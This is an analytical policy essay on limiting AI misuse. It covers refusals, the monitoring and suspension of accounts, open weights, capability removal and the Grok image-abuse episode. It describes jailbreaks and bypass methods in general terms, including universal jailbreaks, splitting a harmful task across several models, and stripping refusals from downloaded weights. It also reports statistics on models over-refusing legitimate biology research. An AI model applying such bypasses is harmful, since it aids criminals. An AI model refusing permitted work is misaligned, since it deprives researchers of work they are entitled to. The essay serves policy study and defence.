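Kamachee and colleagues found that a few open-weight models dominate sexual video generation. On one large sharing site and its archive, one model family accounted for 62% of search results for sexual model variants and 41% of those for other variants. The same family accounted for 94% of sexual videos and 91% of other videos on the site, which suggests that its general popularity explains much of its share. The study compared only open-weight models, so it can't show that closed models are misused less.

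AI removes the main obstacle to harm more clearly with child sexual abuse material than with fraud, because little else prevents the harm once a file exists. Before 2022, making a convincing fake took a lot of time and skill with photo-editing software. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* warns that criminals can now make abusive material at scale with minimal technical knowledge.

Many users don't even need to persist, because someone else has removed the safeguards and put the model behind a simple website. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 34 such services with more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. It is unlikely that all those visitors would have learned to edit photographs, so N itself has probably grown with availability.

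That is also a reason to think modest obstacles would help, since casual users are the most likely to give up. Kamachee and colleagues argue that added friction reduces harm even when it can't prevent every case. They recommend acting on the few developers and sharing platforms that supply the many apps and websites.

### Biological weapons

For biological weapons, researchers have directly tested whether access to AI raises the chance of success. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet without AI or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

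The companies' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, were off during the trial, so it doesn't measure how well safeguards work. It compares q, the chance of success with the capability, to q₀, the chance without it.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate. The data are consistent with AI greatly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

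Hong and colleagues planned the trial around success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people finished. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is good evidence against an enormous effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Other results from the trial suggest some benefit. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), and at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, although it uses much more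 of the data.

The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

The trial may overstate or understate what a real attacker could do with a model's help. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But the participants were novices using models from mid-2025. Later models are more capable, and Hong and colleagues note that people who already know some biology can judge a model's answers better. A trained biologist with a 2026 model might gain much more, or might need the model much less, and we can't tell which from this trial.

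The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) reports that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major biological, chemical or cyber attack with AI's help as a credible concern, though, as the title implies, none had happened by October 2026. For now, a lack of AI help doesn't seem to be what holds novices back, but the evidence is thin and quickly goes out of date.

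### The argument from means restriction

People who want to limit access to AI sometimes appeal to pesticides and guns. Set out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Making a means of harm harder to get can reduce total harm in a population, even where safeguards on each use achieve little.
2. It works because many of the people it blocks give up or turn to something less effective.
3. AI models make some serious harms easier to commit.
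4. The people most likely to commit those harms can often get past a model's refusals, or find a model that doesn't refuse.
5. People who lose access to a dangerous AI capability will respond much as people did in the public health studies.
6. Limiting the availability of such capabilities would therefore prevent harm that refusals don't.

The Sri Lankan evidence supports the opening claim well, since pesticide bans reduced deaths there and locked boxes made little difference. The claim that blocked people give up or do worse held for household gas in Britain, but not for heroin users in the United States. AI clearly makes abusive imagery easier to produce, but it is uncertain how much it helps novices in a laboratory. The weakest assumption is that people will respond in the same way, and several of the objections concern it.

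A suicidal crisis may pass during a delay, but criminals plan, and a fraudster who is blocked once will still want the money tomorrow.

This is a good objection to borrowing numbers from the suicide research. A pesticide ban that halved deaths is no reason to expect the same from a restriction on AI. But the argument doesn't depend on crises being short. If everyone switches rather than giving up, r is 1, and making the good version unavailable still prevents N × (q − q′) harms, which is 40 of the 50 in the invented example. For people who plan, the effect of a restriction depends on how much worse their next option is. The hackers on the forums were certainly planning, and they still did worse with the models they could download.

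Some misuse is also unplanned. A teenager who uploads a classmate's photograph to a website may be acting on impulse, and might do nothing if the website didn't exist.

**AI supplies knowledge and labour and isn't a physical object.** When a government bans a pesticide, shops and households eventually run out. A model is a file that can be copied at almost no cost, so its supply doesn't run down in the same way. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point about nuclear weapons. Governments could limit their spread because enriched uranium is essential and hard to make. The main techniques for building AI are well known, and rivals can catch up within months.

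However, a restriction affects knowledge and labour differently. Someone who has learned a fact from a model keeps it after losing access, but someone who needs a model to write ten thousand messages has to keep using it, and the developer of a closed model can cut that person off. Restrictions should therefore work better against misuse that relies on AI's labour, as long as the weights haven't been published (see "Open weights and control over access"). A delay of a few months may also help, though a patient criminal can wait.

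Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen society's defences. For biology, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. But those measures are also means restriction, because they limit the availability of a physical ingredient instead of a model. They are closer to banning a pesticide than any rule about AI would be. The disagreement is about which step to restrict, and physical materials are an attractive choice because controls on them work whichever model the attacker used.

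**AI has far more legitimate uses.** Pesticide bans left farmers with other products to use, but a restriction on a general-purpose model would affect programmers, students and doctors as well as criminals. If a million people use a model legitimately and a restriction prevents 40 harms, the restriction inconveniences 25,000 people for each harm prevented. That might be worthwhile if the harm is a death and the inconvenience is filling in a form, but not if the harm is a minor fraud and people lose the model altogether.

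A further difficulty is that AI, unlike pesticide, can also be used to prevent the kind of harm it enables. Companies prevent break-ins by using it to find their own security flaws before attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated bug-finding tools outperformed people for years and were free to download, and that defenders became their main users. They concede that the transition was rough and that, for a time, a 15-year-old could bring down major websites. Garrity also expects that, for now, wider access will help defenders more than attackers.

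If they are right, a blanket restriction on AI that finds flaws could increase hacking, because q would rise as defences got worse. But defenders have to repair the flaws they find. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to find software flaws with AI, but only 126 had led to entries in the public catalogue of flaws. Giving defenders access first would keep much of the benefit and might leave time for repairs.

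The objection is much weaker for a model variant built to make sexual images of a particular woman. Such a variant has no defensive use, and a sharing site can remove it without affecting anyone else's use of the original model.

**One success may harm many people.** In the suicide research, each act usually kills one person, but a biological attack could kill thousands. We can account for this by multiplying each group's expected number of successes by the average number of people harmed per success. If a casual user in the earlier example would harm one person and a persistent user 1,000, then with no substitute available, the refusals still stop 76% of the people but reduce the expected number of victims by only about 20%, from 10,040 to 8,004. Persistent users account for nearly all the remaining victims.

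This difference from suicide strengthens the case for limiting availability, since a safeguard that stops most people is not good enough when a handful can do most of the damage. It also makes the case harder to test. Researchers could evaluate pesticide bans because there were enough deaths every year to show a trend. If the chance of a major biological attack were 5% a year, there would be an 86% chance of seeing none in three years, so nobody could tell from the record whether a restriction had worked. Sri Lanka could ban a pesticide after it became common in self-poisoning, but a government deciding about biological capabilities has to act on indirect evidence, such as laboratory trials with a few dozen people in each group.

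## What a model's refusals can and cannot do

A refusal is usually the first obstacle for anyone who wants an AI model's help with a crime. The model can judge a request only from the conversation and any files or web pages the user has given it, so it can't check who is asking, why they want the answer or what they will do with it.

Users can invent the purpose they give for a request, and the purpose may have little effect on whether a model refuses. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested 88 pairs of requests on one of Anthropic's smaller models. The requests in each pair differed only in who would benefit. The model refused 74.8% of those meant to help other people and 76.5% of those meant to help the user, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

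The kind of answer requested mattered far more. Jordan took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that models had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. After he rewrote each one to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time. So these refusals depended mainly on the kind of output requested, which is sensible to consider because it is one of the few pieces of information available to the model.

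### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor base their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology) on this lack of context. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is close and ask the reader to click. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the criminal doesn't need to show to the model that writes the email. A developer could therefore prevent a model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all.

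They say the same of biological weapons, since most of the questions an attacker would ask concern ordinary laboratory work. Disinformation is even harder to catch, because a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context himself. Someone can also split a harmful task among several models that would each pass a safety test, giving each one only a part that looks harmless.

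The essay allows for a few exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever the user does with it, so a model should refuse to make it. Memorised copyrighted text is another exception. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual imagery made without consent as well, but a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the picture consented. They agreed and withdrew the example, but they still think it is worthwhile for many developers to have their models refuse to make any nude images, because users lose much less than they would if a model refused to write any emails.

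That correction weakens their general claim somewhat, because it means a refusal can be worth having even when the model cannot tell good uses from bad ones, as long as blocking both does little harm. Their biology example also sets a very high standard. They argue that no one could "be sure" a model couldn't help a terrorist unless it refused all bioengineering requests, but a refusal that stops only some attackers still prevents harm.

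Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the wider system or the setting where people use it. He thought blanket statements against either were unhelpful.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "property". O'Keefe calls safety a model property whenever changing the model is a good way to reduce harm. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that, since they say that training models to refuse is not useless. But they deny that anyone can establish whether a model is safe by examining the model alone.

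Narayanan and Kapoor want developers and governments to put most of their effort into defences against misuse outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of known malicious websites, while O'Keefe would decide case by case. His approach fits the examples better, because email scanners are the obvious defence against phishing but there is no equivalent for abusive images. Narayanan and Kapoor are right, though, about what a safety test means. A test of refusals can't show how many people will get help with harmless-looking parts of a crime, because the model has no reason to refuse those parts.

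### Scores per request and per person

Even for openly harmful requests, a refusal rate is easy to misread. Suppose that a model refuses 99% of them, and that each try has an independent 1% chance of getting through. Someone who tries 100 times then gets at least one answer with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting an answer. Raising the refusal rate to 99.9% would cut that chance to about 10%.

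The score is accurate for people who ask once. If 800 casual users each make one request and 200 persistent users each make up to 100, about 8 casual users and 127 persistent ones get an answer.

Real tries aren't independent. Repeating the same prompt often gets the same response, so 100 tries are worth much less than the calculation assumes. Jordan took 4,518 cases in which a model had refused a prompt, leaving out the most harmful prompts, and repeated each prompt four more times in new conversations. The model gave a mixture of refusals and answers in only 399 cases, about 9%. (That leaves out some cases where the two models judging the responses disagreed.) If the responses were independent, mixtures should have been much more common, unless each prompt was either very likely to be refused or very likely to be answered.

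A refusal also changes how a model answers later requests, in opposite directions for different models. Jordan asked nine models for mildly contentious opinions about institutions, either directly or after the model had refused a larger version of the same request. Anthropic's Opus 5 answered 29% of the direct requests but 66% of those that followed a refusal. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share fell from 25% to 2%. On requests that models had refused in standard tests, an earlier refusal made none of the six models tested significantly more willing to answer, so the Opus 5 result doesn't mean that the model is easily persuaded to help with crime.

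People also learn from failed attempts and share what works, which can make success within 100 tries much more likely than calculated. Someone who finds a reliable way past the refusals has much more than a 1% chance on the next request. The 63% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit. It still shows that a developer who reports only a refusal rate leaves out the number that matters most for persistent users, which is the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

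### What a closed service adds

Besides checking users and closing accounts, the developer of a closed model can use separate filters to screen requests before the model answers them and check the answers before the user receives them. The developer can also look for suspicious patterns across many conversations and update the safeguards after a successful attack.

Monitoring helps supply the context that a single request lacks. One request for a persuasive email looks innocent, but hundreds from the same account, for emails to different companies, look less so. Narayanan and Kapoor consider monitoring a much easier technical problem than building safety into the model, because an analyst can judge the whole account and doesn't have to decide within seconds. Sometimes the analyst can also start from a real attack and look for the account behind it. The risk of suspension or prosecution may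 deter some people from attempting misuse.

Suspension changes the arithmetic of repeated tries considerably. Let a be the chance that a try succeeds and m the chance that a failed try leads the developer to close the account. The chance of succeeding before the account closes is

a ÷ (a + m − a × m).

If a is 1% and m is 5%, this chance is about 17%, however many times the person tries. Even a monitor that acts on only one failed try in twenty therefore helps a great deal. But someone who can open five accounts, one after another, can raise the chance to about 60%, so suspension works much better when the developer checks who is opening an account.

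It is hard to find out how well these layers work in practice. The best public figures come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tries to defeat developers' safeguards, often with the developers' cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in late 2025, says the institute found a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting past the safeguards that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. Answers obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

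Getting around a model's refusals had come to take more work, however. For one leading system, an expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method for getting answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, it took more than seven hours and a new method. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer. Seven hours of work is enough to stop someone who is merely curious, but a group planning an attack over months could easily spend that long.

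A workaround also has to be found only once, so the protection depends on how quickly the developer notices and blocks it. The criminals complained that workarounds stopped working within a week, which suggests that at least some developers were quick.

These comparisons come from biology, one of the best-defended areas. The Institute found much less progress elsewhere, and some systems answered some malicious requests without any attack. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The Institute's explanation is that the strength of safeguards depends on how much effort a company puts into them.

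OpenAI (2026) released GPT-5.5 with what it called its strongest set of safeguards to date. The Institute then found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks with many steps, according to the news site The Decoder. The jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

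There is less evidence on monitoring and suspension. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers disclosed too little for outsiders to judge them. OpenAI says its published results for GPT-5.5 come from offline tests except where noted, and offline tests can't measure how many abusive customers the company catches or how many return under another name. Those figures would measure availability better than any refusal rate.

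### People who stop at the first refusal

Unlike people who are trying to get past a refusal, casual users may ask once, out of curiosity or anger, and then lose interest. If casual users make up most of the people who might cause some kind of harm, even a refusal that is easy to get around could prevent a lot of it.

People in distress are a particularly important group. The UK AI Security Institute reports that more than a third of people in the UK have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. A person in a suicidal crisis may tell the model how they feel, which gives it some of the context that a fraudster would hide. A refusal to give harmful information is then much better informed than a refusal to write a phishing email.

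A refusal may also give the crisis time to ease, as the barriers on the Bristol bridge gave staff time to intervene. The barriers worked alongside people who could help, and a model should likewise do more than decline, because a bare refusal might leave the person feeling more alone. It can stay in the conversation, encourage them to contact someone they trust and direct them to a crisis service.

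This case for refusals rests on research into physical barriers, so it supports expecting a modest benefit but not a specific estimate of its size. A refusal only withholds information, and the person may already have the means of harm at home. The locked pesticide boxes are a reason not to assume that any delay saves lives. A refusal does have one advantage over those boxes, which is that the person in crisis doesn't control or maintain it.

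### Grok in January 2026

The abuse of Grok's image generator is a rough test of how much a weak barrier can do, because for a time there was hardly any barrier. Users of X could upload a photograph of a real person, have Grok undress or sexualise them for free, and share the result on the same site.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, examined 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. The Decoder reports that CCDH, with AI help, classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. That implies about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, or roughly 190 a minute. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone could make the estimate for children about a fifth too high or too low, and classification errors could add to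 that. The count also doesn't measure how many of the adults were real people who hadn't consented.

By 9 January, users needed a paid subscription to make or edit images with Grok on X, but they could still generate images without one in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Mahima Kapoor's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026) reports that X announced new measures on 14 January to prevent Grok from undressing real people in images.

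The first measure limited availability, because users had to pay for the tool and the payment could help identify them. The second was a safeguard on use. Working out which did more would require counts from before and after each date, but CCDH's count stops on 8 January, before the restrictions began. A fall in later numbers wouldn't settle it either, because use of the feature had peaked on 2 January, about a week before X restricted anything, according to an analysis reported by Firstpost (2026). Some of the decline would therefore have happened anyway as people got bored or the publicity faded. Researchers would also need to count images from the Grok app and rival tools, in case users moved there.

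The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* reports that two other image generators, ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, had been "far less visibly abused at scale" than Grok. It notes that ChatGPT filters unsafe requests before it makes an image, and that Nano Banana prohibits sexually explicit content. The Centre concludes that even basic safeguards can be effective, though it expects some users to find ways round them over time.

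That is reasonable evidence that refusals reduce abuse, since both rivals were widely available and could edit photographs. It isn't conclusive, because Grok differed in other ways. It worked inside X, a social network where users could see each other's requests and had an audience for the results. Elon Musk, who owns X, had also drawn attention to the feature by sharing a bikini picture of himself. Abuse of ChatGPT or Nano Banana may also be less visible because people make the images in private. But 3 million images in eleven days is so many that a large part must have come from people who made them because it was easy. It is unlikely that most of them would have learned to run a downloaded model instead.

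The Centre also found, in data from 7 January, that a few accounts had posted a substantial share of the abuse. Refusals might have stopped the many people who tried it once or twice, but suspension would have been the better response to accounts that posted constantly.

Neither would have removed the images already in circulation. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Some remained available through a direct link after the posts containing them were gone.

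### The cost to legitimate users

Refusals that prevent some harm also hinder people with good reasons to ask. Older tests use harmless questions that sound dangerous, and models now do so well on them that Jordan calls several of these tests close to saturated. Specialists in sensitive fields still have much more trouble getting answers.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured refusals in biology. They wrote 141 requests for help with protein design, in 47 sets of three. Within each set, the task stayed the same, but the protein came from a human, a dangerous germ, or a more strictly regulated source, such as a toxin. In May 2026, they gave every request to each of 19 models five times.

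On average, the 19 models refused 20% of the requests about human proteins, all of which were legitimate research. Thirteen models refused 6% or less, and the other six refused between 32% and 91.5%. Whether a model refused a biologist's request therefore depended mostly on which company's model she used.

Stricter models didn't necessarily catch more of the dangerous requests. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the requests about human proteins, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 77%. Both refused every request in the most sensitive category and all 15 plainly harmful requests in a separate set. xAI's Grok 4.20 also refused all 15, but it refused only 3% of the requests about human proteins. A model can therefore refuse obvious threats without a high rate of mistaken refusals.

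Opus 4.7's extra strictness could still have a benefit that the benchmark doesn't measure. It may make the model harder to attack with disguised or repeatedly reworded requests. Weidener and colleagues can't rule that out, because nobody disguised their 15 harmful requests or kept rewording them as a persistent attacker would. They also score models partly on how often the models refuse requests about the most sensitive proteins, although those requests had a legitimate research purpose too. A model that refuses them all does well on this measure, but it also turns away scientists developing treatments for the same toxins. The model is separating requests by subject, and not knowing their purpose is as much of a problem here as it was with phishing.

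Repetition also hurts legitimate users. When an AI agent runs a research task with many steps, one refusal can stop the whole task. If each of 20 steps has an independent 4% chance of a mistaken refusal, the agent finishes without one only 44% of the time. A scientist can rephrase the request or switch models, but that takes time, and the new model may refuse almost nothing. Three of the 19 models refused only about 1% of the plainly harmful requests.

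Better information about the user could reduce these mistakes without making the model more permissive for everyone. Nearly all of the refusals from Anthropic's models in the benchmark cited safety policy in much the same words, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign that they came from a filter in the service rather than a fresh judgement by the model each time. A developer can relax a filter for a laboratory after checking its identity and work once, so that its scientists no longer have to persuade the model with every request. The burden then falls mainly on students, small companies and independent researchers who find it harder to prove who they are.

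## Open weights and control over access

A developer can relax a filter for a vetted laboratory only because it runs the service the laboratory uses. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately without asking permission. This helps biologists whose requests a closed model refuses, but it equally helps everyone else whose requests are refused, including any who intend harm.

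### What publication takes away

According to the UK AI Security Institute's analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, improve the safeguards after someone defeats them, choose the model's users or withdraw the model. It cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded. Those copies include the model's trained refusals, but users can remove them with further training.

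Losing the power to close accounts matters most when users are persistent. In the earlier example of a closed service, someone with a 1% chance per try had only about a 17% chance of eventually succeeding if one failed try in twenty led to suspension. With a private copy, failed tries can't lead to suspension, so m is zero and the same formula gives 100% for someone who keeps trying.

The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, in late summer 2026. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but people who download the model can run it without those systems. Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people changed or used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

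Researchers at Anthropic then tested the remaining safeguards and report that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in that result. But AISI also met little resistance from the two earlier open-weight models it tested. One occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers usually needed only a few more tries to get past a refusal.

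Users can download models with the refusals already removed. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in Transformer. The number was about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The count is of models, not users, and probably includes many versions of the same few originals, so harm has not necessarily grown tenfold as well.

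Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had marketed for hacking. Stokel-Walker found others with similar advertising still on the site, and the company didn't explain why it had removed only that one.

The policy is hard to apply because a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for crime. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says that removing them merely turns a model into "an answering machine". The security expert Alan Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he worries about giving everyone a model with the safeguards already removed.

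### Leaving the skill out

If refusals don't last, the alternative is to leave out the dangerous skill, much as British suppliers took the poison out of household gas. Capability removal lowers q, the chance in the formula for the remaining harm that someone who gets the model's help succeeds, so it should also work on persistent users if they can't train the skill back in.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether filtering a model's training data could make it resist later attempts to teach it dangerous material. They removed text on dangerous biological topics from the data and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Then, acting as attackers, they trained the finished models further on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The filtered models resisted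 well, outperforming methods that developers apply after the main training by more than a factor of ten. Those methods had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of such an attack. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the conversation, for instance through a search tool. Filtering had removed the model's knowledge of the subject, but not its ability to read and reason. Someone who has the right documents can therefore still get help with them, but finding them takes some knowledge, so filtering probably hinders a novice more than a trained biologist.

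The experiment also used small models and indirect measures. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the models in the experiment. A model of that size might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it has read. The researchers also tested what the models knew, not whether a person could make anything with their help.

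Moonshot applied a similar approach to hacking when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, in October 2026. The company had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material mixed into the general training data and to a set of security tasks in the later stage, where the model learns by trial and error. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

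Moonshot then measured the difference on its own test, which gives a model a recently disclosed flaw in real software and three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

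Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, because the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But 81% is still a very high score, and an attacker with a private copy isn't limited to three attempts. The test also measures the model as Moonshot released it, so it doesn't show how easily someone could train the missing skill back in.

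Kimi K3's low score may have resulted from a kind of accidental capability removal. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained little hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is one reason K3 was much weaker at hacking than at other things. If so, the removal didn't last. K3's score rose from 33.3% to 81% after Moonshot gave it much more general training, even though Moonshot took care to leave out security material.

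Filtering worked better in biology, most likely because much of the danger there lies in specialised facts that a model can't easily reconstruct if it has never read them. Hacking depends far more on general programming skill. Removing enough of that skill to make a model a poor hacker would probably also make it a poor programmer, which few people would want. But the two studies also differ in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the beginning, whereas Moonshot started from a model it had already trained. Earlier and stricter filtering might remove more of the hacking skill than Moonshot managed.

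### Why a dangerous capability gets cheaper

A developer that keeps its weights private controls only its own model, and other developers usually reach the same level soon afterwards. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. The fall was much steeper on one test of PhD-level science. Scoring 75% cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

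Prices for hacking tasks have also fallen, but unevenly. AISI compared open-weight models with similarly skilled closed models from several months earlier, using tasks that both models in a pair always solved. At advertised prices, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

The cost of building a model with a given ability falls over time, as does the cost of using one. The policy researcher Helen Toner centres her argument on this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes between two things a government might want to control: the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any moment, and a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Frontier models stay so expensive to train that only a few companies can afford it, but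 a fixed capability may need a world-class computing centre when it first appears and only a good gaming computer a couple of years later. Misuse is a problem of fixed capabilities, because a model that could help someone attack a power grid last year can still do so when it is no longer among the best.

How long a capability takes to reach open-weight models depends on how one measures it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's general score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on its release.

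Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead measures models by the length of the tasks they can finish. Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combines several hacking tests into one index.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, selected releases | About 2 to 6 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
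| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025, so the gap in that field had narrowed. Raschka's figures for general ability show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024, and some later models were further behind. All these estimates count from the day a closed model became available to testers or the public, but a company may have had the capability for months before then.

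GLM-5.3 is a useful case because the capability it matched was new. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues call it the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Blanco (2026) reports that in Anthropic's test on known browser flaws, GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Barry's broader index puts GLM-5.3 further back, at about the level closed models had reached before Mythos Preview. On either measure, defenders had only months to prepare.

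Model weights become openly available only if a developer decides to publish them. If Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot all stopped releasing weights, the lag between closed and open models would grow quickly. But as costs fall, more companies can afford to train a model at any given level of capability, and only one of them has to publish its weights for an open model to exist at that level.

### What delay can buy

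Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Once a closed model can do something dangerous, people know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do, and can build defences in the meantime. For hacking, she suggests training the operators of power grids and other essential services, building the newest models into security software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. Her suggestions for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and improving outbreak detection. She offers these as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in either field.

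Let B be the length of the buffer in months and T the number of months that defenders need after the capability appears. If T is longer than B, people are exposed for

T − B

months. With a buffer of 5 months and defences that take 12, the exposure lasts 7 months. Delaying the release of open weights by another 2 months would cut it to 5. Starting the defensive work 3 months before the capability appears, because tests showed it was coming, would cut it to 4. Toner recommends both kinds of measure, limited delays and better forecasts.

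Delaying the release of a model's weights is worth much less if nobody uses the time to prepare defences. The delay then only postpones the harm, which has some value but leaves people just as vulnerable when the weights come out. Once the defences against a particular threat are ready, further delay gives no more protection against that threat and keeps legitimate users waiting.

The current lags look very short for some of the measures Toner suggests. A security team might repair an urgent flaw within days, but a new kind of vaccine takes years. Forecasting can partly make up for this by letting preparation start earlier. Toner thought the buffer for AI's ability to help novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, but the trial by Hong and colleagues later found no clear benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025. If her warning was early, the mistake is fairly minor,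 because the preparations would also help against natural outbreaks.

She doesn't promise that the approach will work. Several new threats might arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that makes models in circulation much better at hacking. The second case would leave no buffer, because the weights would already be on people's computers.

### Releasing a model in stages

Anthropic tried to create a buffer with Claude Mythos Preview by giving it only to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after the announcement.

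Those months helped defenders find flaws, but the small number of resulting entries in the public catalogue suggests that fixes lagged, though the catalogue may undercount them because not every fix gets an entry. An attacker with GLM-5.3 might also find the flaws that defenders have found but not fixed. In the arithmetic above, Anthropic increased B, but T depends on thousands of programmers, many of them volunteers, who have to check each report and write a fix.

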